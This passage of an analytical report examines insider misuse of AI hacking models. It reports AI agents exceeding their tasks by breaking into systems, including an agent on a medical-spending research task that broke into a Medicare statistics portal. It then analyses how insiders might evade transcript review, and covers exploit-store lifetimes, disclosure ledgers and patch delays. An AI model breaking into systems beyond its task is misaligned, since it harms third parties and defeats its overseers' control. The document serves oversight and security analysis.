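A model that stops could obstruct an insider, as a reluctant colleague would. But Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. All three models also had normal safety training, which the helpful-only versions lack. An insider on the testing team may be able to choose which version to use.

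OpenAI took nearly three months to tell the victim of another break-in, this one in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

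OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after searching through what the company called billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

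OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September, he also said the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

A review like Anthropic's, which covered only cybersecurity evaluations, would have missed this agent because it wasn't taking a hacking test. Someone looking for misuse by insiders has the same problem on a larger scale, because the task at the top of a transcript may contain no mention of hacking.

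| Break-in | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | How the target found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Noticed it and published on 16 July |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | Earliest in April | By 24 July | Anthropic told two on 27 July and was still trying to reach the third on 30 July |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed on 10 September |

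Four organisations' accounts are public, and only Hugging Face caught the break-in itself. If, for illustration, each target had a one in four chance of noticing an intrusion, independently of the others, an insider who broke into one organisation would go unnoticed 75% of the time. The chance of going unnoticed by every target would fall to 24% (0.75^5) with five targets and about 6% with ten. Four cases are far too few to establish the real rate, and a bank's security team is probably more alert than the people who look after a statistics website. But the calculation shows why a single theft is much easier to hide than a campaign against many institutions.

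An organisation that notices an intrusion also has to work out who is behind it. On 16 July, Hugging Face had thousands of logged actions but still couldn't name the attacker. OpenAI had the rest of the evidence, and the two companies identified the attacker by comparing what they had. An insider's employer might never make that comparison, particularly if the insider would have to approve it.

### Administrators and the Trenchant thefts

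An administrator who controls the logs may have no work reason to use a hacking model, and would need someone else's permission or account to run one. Their advantage comes after the model has been used, when they can see what the company knows and may be able to change the records if nobody else keeps a copy.

The nearest human precedent is Peter Williams, who worked at Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds vulnerabilities and sells exploits to the US government and selected allies. Williams had previously worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, the equivalent of the US National Security Agency. He stole eight exploit components from Trenchant and sold them to a Russian broker, Operation Zero, which advertises that it resells to the Russian government.

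*The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, by the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day, details the sales. Williams first contacted the broker in April 2022 under the name John Taylor. He agreed to a price of $240,000 for the first item and later sold another for $2 million. The contracts were worth more than $4 million in total, including payments for keeping the exploits working after the sale. He collected about $1.3 million, while his job paid him over $2.25 million in the same period.

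Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet, so that nobody could steal it remotely. But Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all activity, logs and data on that network, including the exploits.

The company learned of the leak in October 2024, when the FBI told it that a foreign broker had obtained some of its tools. Williams became general manager that month and oversaw the internal investigation. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports that the investigation concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly used an isolated device to go online.

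Suspicion then fell on one of Williams's subordinates. In February 2025 Williams told the man by video call that he was suspended, and the company later fired him. Colleagues told him the company suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. He denied it and said he had worked only on iPhones. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while someone else took the blame.

Williams kept selling, and in June 2025 he signed a $500,000 contract for the eighth item. He sent the code to the broker a few days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts. He told the agents how an insider could probably have taken the material, and later admitted that he had taken it that way. He confessed in August, after agents showed him his contracts and payment receipts.

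Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million. The court later ordered him to pay $10 million in restitution on top of the original $1.3 million, Zero Day reports.

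Williams stole from his employer for about two and a half years before it knew anything was wrong, and for most of another year while people were looking for the thief. He needed no accomplices inside the firm. If a company whose business depends on guarding exploits can miss such theft, an AI company could too.

However, Williams got caught partly because he sold what he stole. Once the broker had the code, Williams couldn't control where it went, and he recognised some of it in use by a second broker in South Korea. An insider who used exploits privately and told nobody would avoid that risk, but they would have to break into the targets themselves, and someone could notice each intrusion.

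A company may also find it harder to track what an AI model produces. Trenchant could compare the circulating code with a list of its own products. But a model can write a new exploit that isn't on any list, and the only record of it may be one transcript among hundreds of thousands.

### Chief executives and founders

A chief executive has less need to hide from monitoring, because they can give the activity an official reason. They can describe an intrusion as an authorised test or as secret work for a government, and staff who see the alerts may have no way to check. They can also decide that a project is too sensitive for the usual reviewers. Forethought is also concerned that an executive could ask for unmonitored access.

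Executives usually need help, which is a weakness. Williams had spent years in the trade and could do everything himself. An executive without that background can now get simpler exploits from the model alone, but for the most advanced chains may still have to involve some of the people best able to recognise what is going on. Someone also has to set up the unmonitored access, and that person then knows it exists.

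The board is the obvious check on the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the Hugging Face incident, and the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Anthropic was discussing a review of its three incidents in which METR would see all the transcripts. An executive can't easily hide an incident once outsiders have seen the records.

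In both cases, though, the company had already found the problem and chose to invite outsiders in. Neither arrangement lets outsiders continuously see what the chief executive does with a model. The thefts from Trenchant were discovered because the FBI had its own information and didn't have to rely on the man running the company.

### Outsiders with stolen access

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected partners, a small group without permission gained access to it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says the group met in a private online channel about unreleased models. The group reached the model through a contractor's systems, apparently with help from an employee of one of Anthropic's contractors.

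Bloomberg published the story two weeks later, after the group had given it screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating the report and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems. Fortune (2026) reported on 23 April that the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access, but hadn't used it for cyberattacks. Its members reportedly said they were motivated by curiosity.

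This group used one of the most closely restricted models in the world for two weeks, and the public learned of it because its members talked to a journalist. A group that kept quiet might have lasted longer. An employee would probably be harder to catch, because employees have legitimate reasons to use the model, while any use by someone with stolen access is suspicious.

The case also shows that the risk extends to people outside a company's staff. The contractor's employee had a legitimate connection to Anthropic but did not work for it, so controls on Anthropic's own employees would not have been enough. Anthropic also depended on how carefully each of the about 50 organisations authorised to use Mythos Preview protected its own access.

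### Two readings of the record

No one at an AI company is publicly known to have deliberately used an internal model to gain power over an institution. The break-ins of 2026 happened by accident during tests and training, and Williams wanted money.

One reason for optimism is that the companies found most of these events themselves and disclosed them publicly. Although no victim had complained, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found a problem that occurred in about one run in 23,500. OpenAI reported a break-in at a government portal that the government hadn't noticed. Both companies had kept records good enough to reconstruct what happened months earlier. A researcher tempted to misuse a model should therefore expect to leave a transcript that somebody may search.

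A pessimist would point out that the companies found these incidents late. OpenAI took at least a week to recognize the Hugging Face break-in and up to 54 days for the Medicare one, and Anthropic took around three months for its earliest case. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI went public, and OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face published. An insider who wanted to copy a minister's correspondence would have finished long before any of these reviews began.

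Both readings are right about employees who can't influence the search. They could probably get away with something quick, but a campaign lasting months would become riskier over time. The record contains much less evidence about executives and administrators. After an accident, everyone involved can look for the cause without much risk to themselves, and publishing it causes the company some embarrassment. When the person responsible can decide what the company investigates, as Williams could, the same transcripts may go unread.

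The lack of a known case is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic's staff have had a model as capable as Mythos Preview for only about nine months. Williams had been stealing for thirty months before his employer heard about it.

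## What a private store of vulnerabilities is worth

The broker that bought Williams's exploits agreed to pay him extra to keep them working after the sale, because exploits don't last. Somebody else may find the same vulnerability and report it to the software's maker. A programmer may remove the flaw by accident while rewriting the code for an unrelated reason. Or the target's security team may catch an attacker using the exploit and figure out how it works. An insider who wants to rely on a private store for a year or two has to find new flaws at least as fast as the old ones disappear.

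### How a store grows and shrinks

Suppose an insider's AI model finds *d* usable flaws a month, and stored flaws stop being usable at a monthly rate *h*. A store of *S* flaws then gains *d* and loses *hS* each month, so it settles at *d*/*h* flaws, where losses equal gains. If discovery stops, perhaps because the insider loses access to the model, the fraction still usable after *t* months is e^(−*ht*), which falls to half after (ln 2)/*h* months.

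If the model finds 100 usable flaws a month and the store loses about 5% of its flaws a month (*h* = 0.05), the store settles at 2,000 flaws, with a half-life of about 14 months. At *h* = 0.30, it settles at about 333 flaws, with a half-life of about 2.3 months. These inputs are illustrative, since no AI company has published either rate.

A durable store also takes longer to fill. Starting from nothing, the first store would hold about 900 flaws after a year, less than half its eventual size. The second would hold about 324 and would have nearly reached its full size.

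An exploit chain that needs four flaws fails as soon as one of them disappears. If each flaw disappears independently at a monthly rate *h*, the chance that all four survive *t* months is e^(−4*ht*). The chain's half-life is therefore a quarter of a single flaw's, or about 3.5 months at *h* = 0.05 and about two and a half weeks at *h* = 0.30.

An insider can compensate by keeping spares. Suppose *h* = 0.30 and the insider has three interchangeable flaws for each of the four steps. After 2.3 months each flaw has a 50% chance of having survived, so each step has an 87.5% chance of still working and the whole chain has about a 59% chance, compared with about 6% without spares. Someone would have to adapt the chain to each spare, but Mythos Preview could already write exploits in hours.

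The supply of new flaws is unlikely to run out. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models it as a pool that shrinks when people find flaws or retire old code, and refills when they write new code, upgrade components or make configuration mistakes. Searching would eventually empty the pool if nobody added flaws, but as long as people keep adding them, *d* may fall without reaching zero.

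The insider's behaviour also affects *h*. If they use an exploit ten times a month and each use has a 2% chance of exposing it, that adds about 0.20 to the exploit's monthly loss rate. This would cut a half-life of 14 months to less than three months. Someone who breaks into many institutions therefore uses up the store much faster than someone who copies one minister's email.

### Estimates from before AI

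Two studies from 2017 give an idea of *h* when people did nearly all the searching. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the American research institute RAND obtained data on more than 200 zero-days from a vulnerability research group. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* put their average life at 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017).

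These figures fit the simple model quite well. With a constant loss rate and an average life of 6.9 years, a quarter of the flaws should be gone within 2.0 years and a quarter should last more than 9.6 years. The real flaws were somewhat more likely to be lost early. An average life of 6.9 years implies a loss rate of about 1.2% a month. At that rate, finding 100 flaws a month would eventually build a store of about 8,300.

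The RAND team also estimated that outsiders independently find 5.7% of the flaws that someone already holds each year, a figure given in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017). *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports a higher figure, with 12.7% of the vulnerabilities in its dataset having more than one finder, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android.

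The teams disagree partly because they studied different flaws. RAND studied flaws that a group had kept private, while the other team counted disclosed flaws in popular products that many bug hunters search at the same time.

The two percentages also cover different periods. RAND's is for one year, and Herr and Ablon note that the choice of interval can change the result a lot. In the other dataset, more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure. So at least 6% of the Chrome flaws had a second finder within a month, which is more than RAND's figure for a whole year. Nobody can rediscover a flaw in the current version once the maker has fixed it, so the 12.7% doesn't measure how many of these flaws others would have found if the first finder had kept quiet.

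Logan Brown, chief executive of Exodus Intelligence, which sells zero-days, doubted RAND's long lifetime estimates. He told Motherboard that the average shelf life was closer to one year, with a maximum of three (Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). His figures may be lower partly because his customers use the zero-days they buy.

| Basis for the loss rate | Loss per month | Half-life | Store at 100 discoveries a month |
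|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, average life of 6.9 years | 1.2% | 57 months | about 8,300 |
| Illustration, slow | 5% | 14 months | 2,000 |
| Brown, average life of one year | 8.3% | 8.3 months | 1,200 |
| Illustration, fast | 30% | 2.3 months | 333 |

### How often AI systems find the same flaws

In 2026, open-source maintainers began to receive reports of the same flaw from several finders at once. In a message that Willison (2026) quoted in April, Willy Tarreau wrote that security reports for the Linux kernel, which he helps handle, had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. He added that duplicates now arrived daily, which had never happened before. Later that month, another kernel maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026), wrote that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge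 a fix.

Samba, a program for sharing files between different kinds of computer, has a similar problem. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) estimated that maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs are reported more than once. The implied loss rate, *h*, depends on how long the second finder had. If the second finder typically had a month, *h* would be about 40% a month, and if they had three months, it would be about 14% a month. Either would be at least ten times RAND's rate.

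Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, blamed duplicate bug reports on "different people finding the same things with the same tools" (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). The kernel's documentation now requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware. Keeping a flaw confidential achieves little if several other people found it on the same day.

These finders mostly used tools that anyone can get, so an insider would be unwise to hoard a flaw that such tools can find. An insider needs flaws that other models miss, and controlled tests give some idea of how common those are.

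Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and software tools on the same program, a gateway that passes requests to AI models. The program's flaws weren't public at the time. Together, the combinations found 265 security flaws, of which only 38 (14.3%) were each found by only one model. The open-weight GLM-5.3 found the most, 160 in two runs. For this kind of code, somebody else's model could also find most of the flaws an insider keeps secret.

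The results are different for older and more intricate code. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 flaws that an AI system had already discovered. The best model found 65 in four passes. Every model found 21 of the flaws when it also had a briefing on the code, and no model found 11 of them. Nine of those 11 were in programs written in C, the language of most operating systems and much of the internet's infrastructure. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code but only 31% of those in C.

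The researchers told the models which files to examine. They also work with AISLE, the company whose system originally found the flaws. An outsider who had to search a whole operating system with the same models would probably find fewer flaws.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tried something similar with six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. Even when given the right file, GPT-5.5 found only three of the six in three attempts at each, and it found one of those three while looking for a different flaw. GPT-5.5 had done about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's tests, so two models can be similarly good at hacking and still miss many of the flaws the other finds. But each attempt had a small budget, and a determined searcher could make many more attempts.

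The overlap may be lowest in closed-source software, where outsiders have the compiled program but not the source code. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models search 12 core components of Windows. For 77 of the 110 zero-day findings, another model had examined the same function without ever reporting a flaw there.

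The flaws also lasted. The models searched a version of Windows from December 2025, and when the researchers tried the results on a version released nine months later, 146 distinct flaws still crashed it. Anyone who had found those flaws in December could still have had them nine months later, even though Microsoft, a partner in Project Glasswing, had access to Mythos Preview for much of that time.

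*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) gives another reason to think defenders and attackers often find different flaws. It compares the products of companies in Project Glasswing with those of other groups, including Chinese firms. Attackers weren't using the extra flaws that companies found with AI, and the number of zero-days in Glasswing products didn't change. That number should have fallen if the companies had been finding flaws attackers already had. It may still fall, since the programme began only in April.

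Anthropic has lost some flaws from its own store because others found them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), of the security company VulnCheck, checked the flaws whose details Anthropic had published by about September and found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's records listed 202 fixed flaws at the time. In an earlier case, AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

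So *h* has no single value. Suppose half of a store of 1,000 flaws disappears at 30% a month and the other half at 5%. After a year about 288 would remain, only 14 of them from the first half. At a single average rate of 17.5%, 122 would remain. After a few months, a store consists mostly of flaws that others have trouble finding, which are the ones an insider would want.

Loss rates can also jump when a model comparable to the internal one becomes public, which took about five months for Mythos Preview. A flaw that only the internal model could find may stay undiscovered until then, but afterwards many people can search the same code with similar ability. An insider who keeps getting newer models can replace the lost flaws, but not after leaving the company.

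### Whether the list matters if the model can make another

If a model can find new flaws on demand, an insider may not need a store of them. Access to the model would then be the valuable thing, and a company that destroyed its list of unreported flaws would remove little of the danger.

The costs support this objection. In the Windows study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws for $4,318, or about $37 each. Most would only crash the machine or leak data, but 24 were of the kinds that might let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges, at about $180 each. The model was not running out of flaws to find, since it found 43 new ones in the last third of its budget, compared with 22 in the middle third.

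In the simple model, a store of *d*/*h* flaws represents 1/*h* months of searching. An insider who lost the store would need 20 months at the old pace to find as many flaws again if *h* = 0.05, but only about 3.3 months if *h* = 0.30. More computing power would shorten both times. The faster flaws disappear, the more the insider's power depends on the AI model rather than the store.

But finding some flaw is much easier than finding one that suits a particular purpose. Of GPT-6 Sol's 116 flaws, 99 were in three components that read disks and disk images. Kim and colleagues included the Windows licensing driver as a high-value target because even a program confined to a sandbox can reach it. GPT-6 Sol found one flaw there, and the other six models found none. An insider who needs a way out of a sandbox next week can't count on the model to find one in time, and would be better off already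 having one.

An employee can also copy a list of vulnerabilities and take it to another job, whereas the company can switch off their access to the model on the day they leave. Every new search with the model creates a transcript at the company, unless somebody has turned the records off, but using a stored exploit doesn't. A company that monitors its model closely could still miss the use of exploits that the model wrote months ago.

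So the list is most useful to an employee who may lose access to the model or who needs a rare flaw at short notice, and less useful to a chief executive who controls the model for years.

### Deciding what to keep

Governments also keep vulnerabilities for spying and law enforcement. In the United States, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to keep a flaw or disclose it. The "equities" are the interests at stake. In a talk on the RAND study, Ablon (2017) listed these as defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with other countries.

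This choice depends largely on how likely others are to rediscover a flaw. If rediscovery is unlikely, keeping the flaw secret adds little risk to the public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose the flaws the National Security Agency holds. In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues suggested that rediscovery of flaws the government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They left that estimate out of the summary when they revised the paper a few months later.

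By this reasoning, the large number of duplicates in 2026 strengthens the case for disclosing flaws in popular open-source software. It strengthens the case less for closed-source software, where different models seem to find different flaws. The reasoning assumes that whoever decides whether to disclose a flaw cares about the risk to the public. An insider who wants leverage over a bank may prefer that the bank stay exposed.

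Anthropic's closest equivalent to the VEP is its disclosure policy. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the company aims to publish details after 30 days for those rated critical or high in severity and after 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out, if that is sooner (Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*). It can depart from this schedule for a "compelling security-related reason". Unlike the VEP, which is used to decide whether to disclose a flaw at all, the policy makes disclosure the default.

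However, Anthropic finds the flaws and decides on the exceptions, and under the policy it doesn't need anyone outside the company to agree to them. It also promises to notify software makers "as soon as possible" but sets no deadline. Even the deadlines it does set can pass without disclosure. In June, Garrity counted ten flaws that were still undisclosed after the 90-day deadline under the earlier rule (*Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*).

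Six outside security firms check flaws for Anthropic before it reports them, so an insider would have trouble secretly holding back a flaw that one of these firms had confirmed. But the firms have reviewed only about a sixth of the candidate flaws.

### What Anthropic's ledger can prove

Since May, Anthropic (2026) has published a ledger of hashes, a much larger version of what Carlini and colleagues did in April. Each entry goes through four steps, which Anthropic explains alongside the ledger:

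1. Anthropic writes a document about one finding. It includes the software affected, the location of the flaw, when the model found it, how to reproduce it and how severe it seems.
2. Anthropic computes the document's hash with a standard function, SHA-3-512, and publishes the hash with a date.
3. After reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers, Anthropic adds the report's status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
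4. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the software and the type of flaw, and normally publishes the original document. Anyone can then compute the hash again and compare it with the one in the ledger.

Changing a single character of the document would change its hash, and no one knows how to write a second document with the same hash. If the hashes match, the finding existed in exactly that form by the time the hash became public, so Anthropic can't have invented or rewritten it later.

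The "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. The ledger had received only two bulk updates by about September, according to Garrity. An outsider who wants to prove when a hash appeared needs a copy of the page saved at that time.

Until Anthropic publishes the document, outsiders can't tell whether there is a real flaw behind the hash. Carlini and colleagues noted in April that the files behind their own hashes "could be empty". If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, only the hash, the date and the fact of the withdrawal stay public. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries. Anthropic may withdraw an entry for an innocent reason, such as a mistake, a duplicate or an edit that produced a new hash, but an outsider can't distinguish these cases from a real flaw that somebody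 decided to keep.

The ledger also can't prove that Anthropic has listed every finding. It covers only those the company has reported or plans to report, and on 2 November it had 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 candidates. Many of the missing candidates are probably false alarms or duplicates, or are waiting for review. Any flaws an insider kept secret would also be missing, and every hash in the ledger would still be valid.

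To test whether the ledger is complete, an auditor would have to start with the models' transcripts and check that each real flaw in them has an entry. This would catch an employee who ran searches on the company's normal systems and kept the results, but not an executive who had arranged to use the model without transcripts.

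## From reported flaw to installed patch

After an AI company reports a flaw to the software's maker, the maker still has to write and release a fix, and users such as hospitals and power companies have to install it. An insider's exploit for the flaw keeps working on an organization's machines until that organization installs the fix. Meanwhile, more and more people learn about the flaw.

| Stage | Who knows of the flaw | What sets the delay |
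|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Staff who can read the model's results | Computing budget |
| Validation | Those staff and the reviewers | Number of skilled reviewers |
| Report | The software's maintainers as well | How many reports maintainers can handle |
| Acknowledgement | Staff, reviewers and maintainers | Maintainers' workload |
| Fix | Anyone who reads the code, if it is open source | Difficulty of the repair, testing |
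| Release | Anyone who compares the old and new versions | Release schedule |
| Installation | Anyone who reads the published details | Testing, downtime, restarts |

### Where Anthropic's findings get stuck

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real. But they thought only 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) deserved a high or critical rating.

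Checking a suspected flaw takes much longer than finding it. A reviewer has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write a report for the maintainers. Some maintainers ask for unchecked findings instead, which reach them sooner but leave them to weed out the false alarms.

By 2 November, according to Anthropic, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they had reviewed. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, 3,225 of them without an outside check. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports and patched 629 flaws, about one in eight of those reported. By 22 May, Anthropic had counted 97 patches for 1,596 reports, about one in sixteen.

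Between those two dates, the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and the number of patched flaws by just over three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 flaws still open in November. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some of the unchecked reports are false alarms, maintainers won't bother to fix some real bugs, and Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes. Even so, reporting a flaw doesn't mean that anyone will fix it soon.

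### A list of confirmed, unfixed flaws

Of the 6,009 flaws that the outside firms had confirmed by November, Anthropic had passed 1,862 on to maintainers. Fewer than the remaining 4,147 were still unreported, because the firms also count flaws that someone else had already reported. Anthropic blames limited capacity for the delay. In May it had 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity waiting, more than the 530 it had reported.

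A spy would find this queue more useful than the full list of candidates, because reviewers have already removed the false alarms and rated the severity of what remains. Anthropic's records also include instructions for reproducing a flaw, so someone who can read them doesn't need access to the model that found it. Possible insiders therefore include people who manage the reports and, to some extent, staff at the outside firms.

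Even a partial leak could be enough for someone to find an unpatched flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, well before the public patch. Anthropic's public ledger contains no such hints before the disclosure period ends.

Someone who manages the queue also knows roughly when each flaw will be reported to the software's maintainers. They could exploit the flaws due to be reported soonest, or move a valuable one to the back of the queue. With thousands of flaws waiting, a delay of several months would be easy to explain. But a longer delay makes it more likely that someone else will find the flaw, and VulnCheck expects this to happen with many of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog.

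### Disclosure deadlines

Anthropic's deadlines start only when it reports a flaw. Maintainers get 90 days for flaws it reports before 1 January 2027, and 30 or 45 days after that. Anthropic allows several exceptions:

- A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days.
- If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days, with 7 more if the maintainer is working on a fix and needs them.
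- If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and publish at the deadline.
- Once a patch is available, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before it publishes full technical details, so that users have time to install it.
- Anthropic can change a deadline if a repair is exceptionally complex or something beyond its control gets in the way.

The 90-day convention, which Google's Project Zero popularized, assumes that the person who found a flaw is probably the only one who knows about it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that security researcher Himanshu Anand argues this is no longer true. The Linux and Samba maintainers now receive duplicate reports, which supports his view.

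Shorter deadlines put more pressure on maintainers, some of whom have already asked Anthropic to slow down. The company said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which would fit within 30 days. But this average presumably covers only patched flaws, which in May were 75 of the 530 serious ones. The rest may well be harder to fix, or belong to projects with nobody free to work on them.

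A disclosure deadline ends the insider's exclusive knowledge of a flaw, but if it passes without a patch, the insider can still use the flaw and so can everyone else.

### Epoch AI's test of visible fixes

An open-source project usually publishes a fix in its source code before users receive it, and the time in between is called the patch gap. Mozilla tries to make the gap safer by describing security fixes as ordinary improvements, but anyone can read the changed code. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, tested whether a freely available model could make use of the changed code.

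In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) set out to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with little money. They tested GLM-5.3 on all six versions of Firefox current between 17 September and 26 October. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) gives further details of the design. For each version, the model got the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on release day. The researchers told it to look for fixes that users didn't have yet, and it worked without help for up to 48 hours.

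The researchers counted an attack as a success if just opening a web page sent a file from the visitor's computer to the attacker. A real attacker could use this to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep a person signed in to a website.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. Its fastest attempt took about 12 hours, and the computing cost roughly $1,000 per version. None of the companies that provided access to the model, including Zhipu AI, blocked the work. The researchers had presented the task as a security exercise, but otherwise did what a real attacker would do.

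The $1,000 doesn't include the preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, partly to build a realistic offline copy of the conditions an attacker would face. Also, the six versions of the browser were released within six weeks and share most of their code, so they are weaker evidence than six different programs would be.

A visible fix alone was also not enough to attack the most recent versions, because the model needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. KIberblick reports that the model found this flaw again in every attempt. Epoch AI reported the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

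The team spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, but these failed. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have worked.

### How much of the insider's advantage survives a visible fix

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Until a fix is visible, that gap may determine whether an outsider can find the flaw. Once the fix is visible, the changed code shows where to look, and the Firefox test suggests that an outsider may need less than two days to build an attack.

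A stronger model builds exploits faster, but it can't save more time than a weaker model would take. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security fixes. It built its first exploit in under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. (This test was easier than Epoch AI's because it covered only the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages, separately from the browser.) The median time between a fix becoming public and its release was 19 days. A head start of a day or two gives an insider little advantage in a 19-day window, so most of the private advantage comes before the fix becomes public.

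An insider may keep more of the advantage in closed-source software. Xiao and colleagues gave several models 21 patches for the core of Windows, along with the old and new versions. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that turned limited access into full control, at about $2,000 each, while Anthropic's public model Opus 4.8 built none. Epoch AI hasn't tested open-weight models on this kind of task, though it expects them to improve.

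An outsider who has read a fix may still be missing another part of the exploit chain, such as a way past the browser's sandbox, and an insider may already have that part in a private store. GLM-5.3 happened to find the part it needed, the second Firefox flaw. Mozilla has since fixed that flaw, so an outsider now has to find another one, and the Chrome result shows that this can fail.

Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them sooner. Shipping sooner helps protect users from any attacker. Keeping fixes private protects users from outsiders, but also prolongs the time when only a few people, perhaps including the insider, know about the flaw.

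### Exploits in hours, patches in weeks

Companies are slow to install even urgent patches. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Verizon's annual data breach report, in which the median time to patch a critical flaw rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025. If companies patched at a constant rate, a median of 43 days would leave about 23% of them exposed after 90 days. An insider couldn't count on a particular bank being among that 23%, but could still find many unpatched hospitals to break into at once.

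Attackers used to be slow too. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 publicly known flaws. In 2026 attackers sometimes need less than a day, though the following examples are striking cases rather than averages. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it became public, and one in a program called Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes. Axios describes an attacker who built an exploit within nine hours and aimed it at government customers of the security firm Dream.

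Organisations have reason to delay a patch, since their IT staff often need to test it first in case it crashes something, and many patches require downtime, as Axios explained in June. Even Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer a Windows update to 90% of a customer's computers, and it forces a restart only on day 11. By comparison, Mythos Preview's slowest Windows exploit took under six hours.

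Hospitals and utilities often can't install patches that fast. Medical devices and industrial control systems may have fixed maintenance windows, guarantees that they will stay running, or firmware (the software built into a device) that only the manufacturer can change. A hospital can't necessarily restart a device that is monitoring a patient overnight, as it could an office computer. Updates for home routers and phones also often take weeks or months to arrive.

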